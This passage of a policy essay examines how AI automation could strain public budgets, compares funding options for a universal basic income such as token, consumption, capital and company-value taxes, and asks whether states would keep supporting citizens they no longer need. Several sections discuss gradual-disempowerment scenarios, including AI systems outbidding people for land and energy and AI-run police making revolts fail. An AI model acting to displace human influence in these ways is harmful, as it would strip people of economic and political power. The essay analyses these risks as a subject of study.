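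How much a government expands public services can determine whether automation helps or hurts its budget. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services such as schools and hospitals, and output grows by 12 percent. The deficit rises by 0.87 percent of output if public services grow as fast as people's demand for them, but falls by 1.54 percent of output if governments provide the same services as before.

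Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from income moving from workers to owners of capital, who are taxed more lightly. Automating public services as fast as the private sector makes them cheaper, but the deficit rises slightly more, by 0.92 percent, because the extra income goes to capital and people want more services as the economy grows.

These figures assume that cash benefits, which cost about 16 percent of the EU's GDP, grow with the economy. If benefits rose only with prices, governments would save about 2 percent of output, more than enough to cover the larger deficit. But benefits would then buy no more than before, even though the economy had grown by 12 percent. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work, and Bastani and colleagues expect the actual pressure on budgets to be greater.

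### Four scenarios for the US budget

The US Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated how AI might change this path if Congress did nothing, but they do not say how likely each of their scenarios is.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Change in debt after 30 years |
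|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | −39% of GDP |
| 2. Inequality grows | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | −49% of GDP |
| 3. Some jobs go and others appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | About −49% of GDP |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | −49% of GDP |

AI improves the budget in every scenario, but mainly because spending grows more slowly than the economy. In the scenario where everyone gains, lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of the 39 points and higher revenue for only 2. Retired Americans' Social Security benefits, for example, rise with prices, so they lag behind when output grows faster. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this continue, because most other federal spending has stayed roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades.

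In the fourth scenario, the economy is 35 percent larger after thirty years than it would have been without the extra boost from AI. Unemployment is 2 percentage points higher, and another 4 percent of adults have left the labor force. Machines make up for the lost work, and all the additional income goes to capital. If labor's share of income would otherwise have been 60 percent, it drops to about 44 percent.

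AI adds twice as much to annual productivity growth as in the second scenario, yet debt falls by no more because the extra income is taxed at a low rate. Dynan and colleagues put the rate at about 10 percent for income from new investments and 28 percent for income from existing assets and unusually high profits. They assume the extra income is split evenly between the two, which gives an average of 19 percent, and then lower this to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent on all their income. If the gains went to both the labor and the capital of these households and were taxed at that rate, debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49 percent.

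The paper lists many possible responses to this scenario:

- Congress could expand unemployment insurance, training and means-tested benefits, or introduce wage insurance.
- It could create jobs in the care of children and older people, or make hiring cheaper by cutting payroll taxes.
- It could encourage people to retire earlier and work shorter weeks, so that more people could share the remaining jobs.
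- It could introduce a UBI, tax capital more heavily, or buy company shares for a public fund or for citizens' own accounts.

The estimated fall in debt does not include the cost of any of these measures. Spread over thirty years, 49 percent of GDP is very roughly 1.6 percent of GDP a year, so a new program costing more than that would use up the whole improvement. Some of the measures could also begin automatically; for instance, the government might start buying shares once capital's share of national income passed a set level.

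### Why labor's share might survive or vanish

A 6 percent fall in the number of workers is a long way from transformative AI. To see how much further labor's share could fall, Growiec and colleagues use a model in which output depends on physical capital and thinking work. Physical capital includes trucks, factories, computers and robots. Thinking work tells the machines what to do, and either people or AI can do it:

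output = F(physical capital, G(human thinking, AI thinking))

Physical capital and thinking work need each other, so the scarcer one earns the larger share of the income. If a town has a hundred trucks and ten drivers, for example, the drivers can charge a lot.

The result then depends on whether AI also needs people. If it is a tool, more AI makes human thinking the scarce input. If AI can replace people, more AI makes their contribution trivial. The table applies simple versions of the model's formula to the income from thinking work:

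| Units of AI thinking per unit of human thinking | People's share if AI is a tool | People's share if AI replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

Workers also keep a lasting share of income if AI takes over only some of the essential tasks. They move to the tasks AI cannot do, which pay well because they limit how much the rest of the economy can produce. Labor's share falls toward zero only when AI can do every essential task.

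The owners of AI software do not keep the income either. Anyone with a spare computer can run another copy of a program immediately, but a new data center or robot factory takes years to build. As thinking becomes plentiful, physical capital becomes the scarce input, and its share of income approaches 100 percent.

For that to happen, AI's capacity to think must keep growing faster than the stock of machines. Yet the paper also assumes that physical capital and thinking work grow at the same rate in the long run. If they did, physical capital's share would settle below 100 percent, and the rest would go to AI software. The paper also barely discusses monopoly. A company that owned the only AI model able to do certain work could charge far more than the model cost to run. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), another economic model, assumes for illustration that such a markup takes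 a quarter of the value that thinking work adds. There, the markup is the only lasting source of AI income to tax, because competition eliminates the net return on machines.

### A tax on the use of AI

If AI software's share of income shrinks, so will the revenue from taxing it, measured as a share of output. Suppose the government takes 10 percent of what people and firms pay for AI. The tax raises 2 percent of output when AI earns 20 percent of national income, but only 0.1 percent when AI has become so cheap that it earns 1 percent. A 10 percent tax on income from physical capital raises more as capital's share grows, from 4 percent of output when the share is 40 percent to 9 percent when it is 90 percent. Computers and robots are physical capital, so a tax on the income they earn would also last.

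A tax on AI use could still raise useful money for a while, since AI's share may climb steeply before it falls. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for one. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly bill customers for them. Under a 10 percent token tax, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so Argentina could collect tax when people there use an American model that runs on servers in Iceland.

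*Position* (2026), a later version of the paper, describes how governments might prevent cheating. Cloud companies, which run many of the models, would check the number of tokens against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model. As a last resort, auditors would look inside the model itself. Researchers have yet to work out reliable methods for the first two checks, so for now the tax office would have to rely on these audits, which companies would resist to protect their secrets.

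A firm could also download a free model and run it on its own computers, so that nobody sold any tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international registry, but that would be a large undertaking for one tax.

They prefer a token tax to a tax on computation because a company that found a way to write the same text with half the computation would owe half the computation tax but the same token tax. However, their token tax is a percentage of the price, so it would halve too if the company passed its savings on to customers. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, but the same sentence can take different numbers of tokens in different models and languages.

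A bigger difficulty is that the proposed token tax would apply only to final use, which leaves out AI that one business sells to another. An insurer that replaced 500 clerks with AI would pay no token tax on it, while someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe would. Businesses would be exempt to avoid discouraging investment. But the tax is also meant to remove the tax advantage that machines have over workers, and the exemption preserves that advantage for businesses, where it matters most.

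Another argument for taxing AI does not depend on raising much money. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), by the three economists who built the model of thinking work, concludes that such a tax becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones.

### Taxes on machines, companies and spending

A tax on robots has to define a robot, and it is hard to say why a robot arm should count when a dishwasher or a spreadsheet does not. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some scholars consider such taxes difficult to define, administer and justify. It adds that South Korea's well-known "robot tax" actually concerned a tax credit for investing in automation. A general tax on capital income avoids the definition problem because it applies regardless of what kind of machine produced the income.

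Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would tax consumption first. A tax on computers or robots discourages building them, which slows the growth that is supposed to pay for the floor. A steady tax on spending does not penalize saving and investment in this way, and rich owners still pay it when they spend their profits. Token taxes fit this plan if they apply only to final use. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so the tax takes a larger share from them, but most of them still gain if the government pays the revenue out equally.

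A consumption tax would fail if AI systems used most of the economy's resources to build more AI, because people would then consume only a small part of what was produced. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital of advanced AI directly. They compare this to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4 percent. A 4 percent tax on AI capital worth $100 trillion would raise $4 trillion a year.

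Growiec and colleagues find that capital taxes reduce inequality more than consumption taxes do, because fewer people own capital. The two papers mostly address different concerns, investment in one and inequality in the other. A government that needs money for the floor soon could combine a consumption tax with a somewhat higher tax on capital income.

Mills would tax the value of companies instead of their profits, which accountants can make look smaller. The tax would start only after an index of job disruption had stayed above 37 for six months. The index adds joblessness among people aged 25 to 54, underemployment and the extent to which pay lags behind prices, so it would also rise when people kept their jobs at lower pay. It is normally about 22, and Mills estimates that it peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies would hand over 0.15 percent of their shares each quarter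 at the threshold, and up to 0.49 percent as the crisis deepened.

Mills calculates that by 2050, with 70 percent of working-age adults out of work, the tax would provide $13,630 a year for each adult and $1.9 trillion for the federal government. But he assumes the value of American companies grows by 7 percent every year from 2025. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the payment would be worth about $8,300 in 2025 money. And $1.9 trillion is little more than a third of what the federal government collected in 2025, so most of its other spending would still need another source.

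### When capital moves abroad

In the opening example, the government could make up for lost wage taxes by raising the tax on capital from 20 to 25.6 percent. If more than about a fifth of the taxable income then moved abroad, the increase would raise no extra revenue.

Data centers and factories are hard to move once they exist, but their owners can build the next ones elsewhere. Profits can move without moving any machines. An AI company can sell the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay that subsidiary for permission to use it. The profit is then recorded in the subsidiary's country, wherever the servers and customers are. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a country that brings the servers within its borders can therefore tax more of the income from the hardware but not the markup on the model. It could withhold tax from payments that cross the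 border, but treaties commonly cap such taxes at between a few percent and the mid-teens.

To limit the damage, governments can agree on a minimum tax, as many have already done for the profits of large multinationals. They can tax sales and spending, because people rarely move abroad to avoid such taxes. They can also tax land and electricity, which AI needs and tax offices can easily measure. But according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite, natural resources earn less than 5 percent of all income, so even a very high tax on them could not replace the tax on wages.

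Another proposal is for governments to cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power, and auction permits to build more. Companies would have to pay before they made any profits, so they couldn't avoid the charge by hiding them. But if only one country did this, companies would build elsewhere.

Large markets have more power here than small ones. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and could respond to token taxes the same way. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the EU did when it passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

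### Does a UBI reduce inequality by itself?

Growiec and colleagues claim that UBI alone is neutral for inequality, so that everything depends on how the government pays for it. The claim is easy to test with two people, one with an income of 20 and the other with 180:

| | Poorer person | Richer person | Gap | Gap relative to average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No UBI | 20 | 180 | 160 | 1.6 |
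| UBI of 50, with money from outside | 70 | 230 | 160 | 1.07 |
| UBI of 50, with a 50% income tax | 60 | 140 | 80 | 0.8 |

Giving each of them 50 leaves the gap at 160, so the claim is true in that sense. But the richer person used to have nine times as much as the poorer one and now has a little over three times as much. The paper measures inequality as the variance of incomes after dividing each by the average, so that inequality does not appear to grow whenever everyone gets richer. On this measure, inequality falls from 0.64 to 0.28. According to a footnote, the Gini coefficient, the most common measure of inequality, would change slightly, but in this example it falls by a third, from 0.40 to 0.27.

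The source of the money still matters. An income tax halves the gap between the two incomes, whereas funding the UBI by taking 50 from each person would leave both with their original incomes. So a UBI reduces relative inequality unless its funding takes as much from poor people as the payment gives them.

### What a modest UBI would cost

Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. They don't give the net cost after subtracting what recipients pay back in tax and what the government saves on other benefits.

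The smaller UBI described earlier pays $12,000 a year and taxes the first $24,000 of earnings at 50 percent. The United States had about 267 million adults in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. Paying all of them would have a gross cost of roughly $3.2 trillion, or a little over 10 percent of GDP.

About 60 percent of adults have a job, and those who earn at least $24,000 would pay back the whole $12,000. The roughly 107 million adults without jobs would keep all of it, or about $1.3 trillion. Low-paid workers would keep part of theirs. If 35 million of them earned $12,000 on average, they would keep an average of $6,000, or about $200 billion altogether. The net cost would therefore be around $1.5 trillion, or 5 percent of GDP.

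The net cost would be lower still if the UBI counted toward Social Security benefits instead of being added to them. Roughly 55 million adults without jobs already receive Social Security, most of them more than $12,000 a year. Counting the UBI as part of their benefit might save $600 billion and bring the net cost down to about $900 billion, or 3 percent of GDP.

Even this is nearly twice the 1.6 percent a year that AI would free up in the fourth budget scenario. It also depends on a steep new tax that would take half of workers' first $24,000, on top of their existing taxes. $12,000 is well below the American poverty line for a person living alone.

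The net cost is low only because most adults earn enough to pay the money back. If half of today's workers lost their jobs, another 80 million people would keep the full payment, and the net cost would roughly double to $1.9 trillion. If nobody earned wages, nobody would pay anything back, and the cost would be $2.6 trillion, or about 8.5 percent of today's GDP, even after the saving on Social Security.

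A tax on capital could pay for this if the government managed to collect it. In the opening example, with labor's share at 10 percent, a capital tax of 25.6 percent kept revenue at its old share of output. A UBI costing 8.5 percent of output would raise the rate to about 35 percent. If output doubled and the UBI rose only with prices, a rate of about 30 percent would be enough. If the UBI rose with national income, the rate would have to stay at about 35 percent however rich the country became.

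## Will the promise be kept when workers are no longer needed?

A government that can tax the owners of machines must also be willing to spend the money on everyone else. Today it has strong reasons to, because the people it supports in childhood, sickness and old age are the same people who staff its offices, serve in its army and pay most of its taxes. If AI did their work, they could still vote and protest, but the state could manage without them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

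### Why states look after their people

Elections are the most visible reason governments serve their citizens, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the state's practical dependence on people may matter even more. A state funded by taxes on wages gains when its people are healthy and skilled, so schools and clinics partly pay for themselves. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that the soldiers have relatives in it. Judges and officials can use their discretion to soften a harsh law.

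AI could generate revenue, patrol the streets, draft rulings and help a government stop protests before they start. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each ministry or company adopts AI because it is cheaper or because a rival already has.

The payments might continue anyway. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on UBI or dividends but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

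*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people bring them profit or could remove them from power. Parents may always want a human teacher for their children, for example, but a government has less reason to fund a school whose graduates will never pay tax. A UBI brings the state no revenue either, and the tax that funds it could leave a country behind its rivals.

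The name of the theory comes from the "resource curse," the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent from oil. Britain is still a long way from that, since taxes on employment raised 46 percent of its revenue in 2024, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*

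The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks rich countries built their welfare states to prevent revolutions. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that elites will have no incentive to support a UBI once they no longer depend on workers, though he presents this as an unlikely disaster.

In all these accounts, people are rather passive as they lose power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that worsens this loss but leaves out feedback that could slow it, such as organized resistance. Some resistance has already worked. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months, and dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment.

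The objection is a good one, but both groups won because their employers still needed them. A strike by people machines have already replaced would not stop any work. Resistance could well change the outcome, but it has the best chance before workers are replaced.

### The vote as a believable promise

In the nineteenth century, rich minorities in several European countries gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich did this to avoid revolution. The rich could have offered money instead, but the poor had little reason to believe that the payments would continue after the threat of revolution had passed. The vote was more convincing because it would still let the poor set taxes then. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded the two economists a share of that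 year's Nobel prize, calls this difficulty in making a believable promise a commitment problem.

Here is an example of their model with invented numbers. Suppose the rich can transfer at most 10 a year to each poor person. A revolution would leave each poor person only 6 a year better off, because the fighting would destroy part of the wealth. Everyone values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. A revolution is then worth 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 to a poor person, and democracy, which pays 10 every year, is worth 100.

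If the rich keep power, they pay 10 now and pay again only in years when revolution threatens. If the chance of a threat in any later year is *q*, their offer is worth

10 + 0.9 × 10*q* ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 + 90*q*

When *q* is 0.2, this is only 28, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. When *q* is 0.8, it is 82, and the rich can keep power by paying off the poor when necessary. People who can often threaten revolt are therefore less likely to get the vote, because they can rely on being paid off. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state before it became a democracy.

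British history fits reasonably well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform of 1832, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots broke out in London's Hyde Park a year before the reform of 1867. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national output to 19 percent by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that new ideals, competition between politicians and pressure from the middle class also helped bring about reform, especially votes for women. With only a handful of countries to compare, nobody can say exactly how much fear contributed.

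In the model, the rich pay nothing in years when a revolt would fail. An AI-run police force could make revolts fail every year, so people who do not yet have the vote might receive nothing. For people who already have the vote, much depends on the model's assumption that nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson thought taking it away would be difficult once parties had formed. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and lost its republic to a coup the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson's later article, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, notes that many Latin American coups were specifically meant to reduce redistribution.

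### What oil has done to democracy

A government funded by oil already depends less on its taxpayers, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of the theory. Many studies have found that autocracies with more oil are less likely to become democracies.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed this. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so Haber and Menaldo used statistical models that follow each country over time, with data from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to favor autocracy. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that no more than eight might have suffered politically.

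*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and models but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Much of the earlier data could reveal very little about that effect, since no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold.

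They also found a flaw in the comparison of 53 countries. Most of those countries became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil did so much faster, leaving the oil states behind.

Andersen and Ross trace the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies or forced them to accept new contracts. Until then, the companies had kept most of the profits. Oil became an obstacle to democracy once rulers received the money themselves, as the theory predicts. For this reason I find their analysis more convincing than Haber and Menaldo's, although it can't rule out every other change around 1980 as the cause.

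It also suggests a risk in public ownership of AI, because a large sovereign wealth fund would put money straight into the government's hands, as the nationalized oil companies did. Shares in citizens' own names would avoid this, so they may be safer in a country whose government already faces few checks.

These findings are mostly about autocracies that failed to become democracies, so they are weaker evidence about whether established democracies would decay. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. That is encouraging for Europe and North America, but oil states have always needed human soldiers and clerks, and a state run by AI might not.

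### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman is one of the best examples of an oil autocracy that has looked after its people. Irwin and colleagues, who want governments to pass a token tax before they lose interest in their citizens, wrongly claim that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, each had a single autocratic ruler and slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Since 2024, Oman has paid a monthly benefit for every Omani child and a pension to every citizen over 60.

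The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion and needed to win people over. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs.

Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Its citizens can vote out a government that misuses the money, whereas Omanis have to hope that their ruler remains generous or afraid of them. Drago and Laine point out that a regime can return to repression after a threat has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolt less threatening.

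Norway is not a full test of the theory, though. By Drago and Laine's figures, its government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, so it still relies heavily on people who work. A full test would require a democracy that could fund itself without workers, and no one has yet seen one.

A rich enough country might keep the floor because it costs so little. If output grew tenfold, a UBI that costs 8.5 percent of today's GDP and rises only with prices would cost less than 1 percent of GDP. Some owners would surely pay that out of kindness, or to avoid trouble. But the rulers of Equatorial Guinea could also have afforded to save far more children than they did.

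### How Alaska's dividend shrank

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Under a formula in state law, eligible residents share half of 21 percent of the fund's earnings over five years. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, for example, each of 600,000 eligible residents would get $3,500.

Governors and legislators followed this formula for decades. Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money, so each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs an appropriation from the legislature every year, like other state spending, and that the governor can veto it.

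The formula is still in the law, but Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider it unaffordable and have abandoned it. The dividend is now often one of the last budget items they settle. In 2021, the governor wanted to pay $2,350, and a legislative committee agreed on $1,100, according to Alaska Public Media (2021). In 2024, legislators spent a quarter of what they withdrew from the fund on the dividend. With a one-time payment for energy costs, this came to $1,702 per person (Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*).

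For 2025, the governor proposed following the formula, which would have paid $3,892 according to NASBO, an association of state budget officers, but Alaskans got $1,000. In April 2026, the state House voted for $1,500 (KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026)), but the final budget included $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs. The state announced the $1,200 total in September (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026)).

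Nearly every Alaskan receives the dividend, and adults can vote, so this record is worrying for anyone who expects voters to protect a universal payment. However, much of the money went to schools and other services instead, so this was not a case of rulers abandoning their people. Paying the full formula in 2025 would have cost about $2.3 billion, almost as much as the $2.4 billion in unrestricted revenue the state expected apart from its withdrawal from the fund.

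Alaska also has no state income tax, and lawmakers could have introduced one instead of cutting the dividend. The cut took the same $2,892 from everyone, which is a much larger share of income for a family living on $25,000 than for one living on $250,000. Poor Alaskans could still vote, but their votes did not prevent this.

### Why rich countries support the old

Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to assume that a floor lasts only while its recipients are useful. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labor employers do not value highly, mainly the old but also many disabled people.

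They also explain how this can last. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others pay for the courts and inspectors that catch him, and they keep paying because they would be caught too if they stopped. This arrangement doesn't require the people who receive the money to work. It could break down, though, if the rich agreed among themselves to stop paying.

Old people are unusually well protected. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. Most pensioners have also paid in for decades and feel they have earned their benefits. Nearly all younger voters hope to grow old, so pension cuts threaten them too.

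Groups without these advantages do worse. Children cannot vote, and adults do not expect to be children again. In 2021, the United States paid most families up to $300 a month for each child. Congress let the payments lapse, and child poverty rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022 on the Census Bureau's Supplemental Poverty Measure. The end of other pandemic aid contributed to the rise.

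How much support people get also depends on whether they have worked. In 2025, disabled Americans with a sufficient work record received an average of about $1,580 a month from Social Security. The federal program for those without one paid at most $967 a month, and recipients could lose that if they had more than $2,000 in savings.

People who lose their jobs to AI will have votes and a history of work, so at first they may be in almost as strong a position as pensioners. Their children may never have worked, so their protection will depend largely on how many others are in the same position. If AI displaces a tenth of workers, the rest may come to see the displaced as one more poor minority. If it threatens nearly everyone's job, most voters will want a good floor for themselves. Mass unemployment could therefore produce a more secure floor than limited unemployment, provided that elections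 still decide what the government does.

### How to bind future governments

No legal promise can enforce itself, but some are harder to break than others.

| Safeguard | Why it is hard to break | How a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right | An ordinary majority cannot repeal it | Amend or replace the constitution, or set the payment very low |
| Courts | A judge can order the government to pay | Limit the court's powers, replace the judges or ignore the ruling |
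| Independent trustees | Politicians cannot spend the money directly | Replace the trustees or change the law that created the fund |
| Individual title | The state has to take property from named owners | Seize the assets, or tax away the income |
| Guarantee won early | People bargain while the state still needs them | Repeal it later, or stop funding it |

Constitutions protect only what they mention. Alaska's has protected the capital in the state's fund since 1976, and the fund has grown very large, but the constitution does not mention the dividend. Germany's protection is stronger because its constitution forbids any amendment that would weaken the principle of human dignity, on which the right to a minimum income rests. But a revolution or a coup could replace the whole constitution.

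Courts are vulnerable to the governments they restrain. In 2010, Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on large public-sector severance payments. Within weeks, parliament passed a new version and took away the court's power to review most tax and budget laws.

Trustees have a similar weakness, because in an emergency the state can use the money for something else. Ireland created a pension reserve fund in 2001, put an independent commission in charge, and barred withdrawals before 2025. When its banks collapsed, parliament changed the law and the government put about €20 billion of the fund into them.

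Shares in a citizen's own name are harder to take away than a benefit, but governments that nationalized oil in the 1970s took assets even from some of the world's most powerful companies. Ownership also depends on police and courts, and an owner without an army or a way to shut down the AI systems cannot do much if they stop protecting her.

It makes sense to secure guarantees early because people have more bargaining power now than they may have later. A program that starts early also gains recipients who will defend it. But Alaskans had received dividends for more than thirty years when their governor halved the payment. An early victory can also lead people to relax while they lose the power to defend it.

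One simple improvement would be to keep paying the floor automatically unless politicians vote to change it, and to require a larger majority or a referendum to reduce it. Alaska's dividend needs a new appropriation every year, so opponents can reduce it by holding out in a budget negotiation, and the governor can cut the amount but not raise it. American Social Security benefits go out without an annual vote, and anyone who wants to cut them has to pass a law in public. A government that no longer held real elections could ignore such a rule, but it would protect people from governments that merely needed the money.

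## Does guaranteed income reduce people's control over their lives?

If a warehouse worker has no savings and her manager keeps changing her shifts at a day's notice, she has to put up with it. With $1,000 a month coming in whatever she does, she could quit and look for something better, and a manager who knew this might treat her better. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argues that real freedom requires the means to live as one chooses as well as the legal right, and he wants a UBI as high as a society can sustain. The American philosopher Karl Widerquist argues that freedom depends on the power to say no. On this view, someone who must work for others to eat cannot really consent to a job, just as a wife without money of her own may be unable to leave a violent husband.

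Opponents expect a guaranteed income to reduce people's control over their lives. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea* argues that champions of UBI "promise liberation but would deliver dependence," and that earned success makes people happier than material comfort does. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides a wage, a job gives people daily structure, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. A monthly payment replaces only the wage, so opponents need not assume that people are lazy to worry about them leaving work. Someone who stays out of work for years may also lose the skills and confidence to return.

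### Four experiments

Several large trials have tested these ideas by randomly choosing people or whole villages to receive money and comparing them with others who received little or nothing.

| Trial | Who received the money | Payment | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month |
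| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 195 villages, about 23,000 people | $0.75 a day for 12 years (44 villages) or 2 years (80 villages), or about $500 at the start (71 villages) | 100 villages that received nothing |
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month for two years | Other people on the same kind of unemployment benefit |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on modest incomes | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 similar people |

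The research organization OpenResearch led the American trial, and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash by mobile phone, runs the Kenyan one. The Finnish trial differs from the others because €560 was roughly what recipients would have received in basic unemployment benefit anyway. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, paid it without conditions or a means test, so recipients kept it if they found a job (*Basic income experiment*, 2020). The trial therefore tested the removal of conditions more than the effect of extra money.

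### How much less people worked

In the American trial, the share of people working or looking for work fell by 3.9 percentage points. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and that their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients used the time mainly for leisure, and did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or improving their skills.

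*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients in the German trial were as likely to have a job as people in the comparison group. This seems to contradict the American result, but with only 107 recipients, the study can rule out only effects larger than about 5 percentage points, so a fall as large as the American one remains possible. German recipients also worked about 1.3 hours a week less, which is close to the American result but could be due to chance.

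In Finland, about 18 percent of recipients found work in the first year, about the same share as in the comparison group. In the second year, 27 percent did, slightly more than in the comparison group, according to the World Economic Forum's *Finland's basic-income trial found people were happier* (2020). The magazine Big Issue puts the difference at six days of work per person. This small gain is hard to interpret because the government introduced new rules for unemployed people in 2018, halfway through the trial.

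Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, surveyed Kenyan villagers after almost two years and found that they worked as much as before but changed the kind of work they did. In villages promised 12 years of payments, people did less farm work for wages and spent more time on their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 percent, and their profits nearly doubled. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reports that a review of 72 other programs in poorer countries found that people worked more on average after receiving cash.

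Dozens of smaller American trials have also reported encouraging results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) covers 30 randomized trials that measured employment. Employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across all 30, but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four that paid at least 500 people. The larger trials deserve more weight because a small trial could easily miss a fall of 3 points. With 150 people in each group, half of them employed, the margin of error is about 11 points. Many trials also lost touch with a large share of their participants, 37 percent on average.

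The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied Alaska's dividend, which has no planned end date, by comparing Alaska with a combination of other states that had followed similar trends before payments began. According to Bernhard and colleagues, Jones and Marinescu found no effect on total employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The two economists suggest that some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, so few people could have lived on it.

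Cash payments have not led large numbers of people to give up work. Where recipients did work less, it is not obvious that they lost any control over their lives, since someone who chooses a free afternoon over earning an extra $60 is exercising control. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for that afternoon, but that objection is about who bears the expense, not about whether recipients control their lives.

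### Did anyone refuse a bad job?

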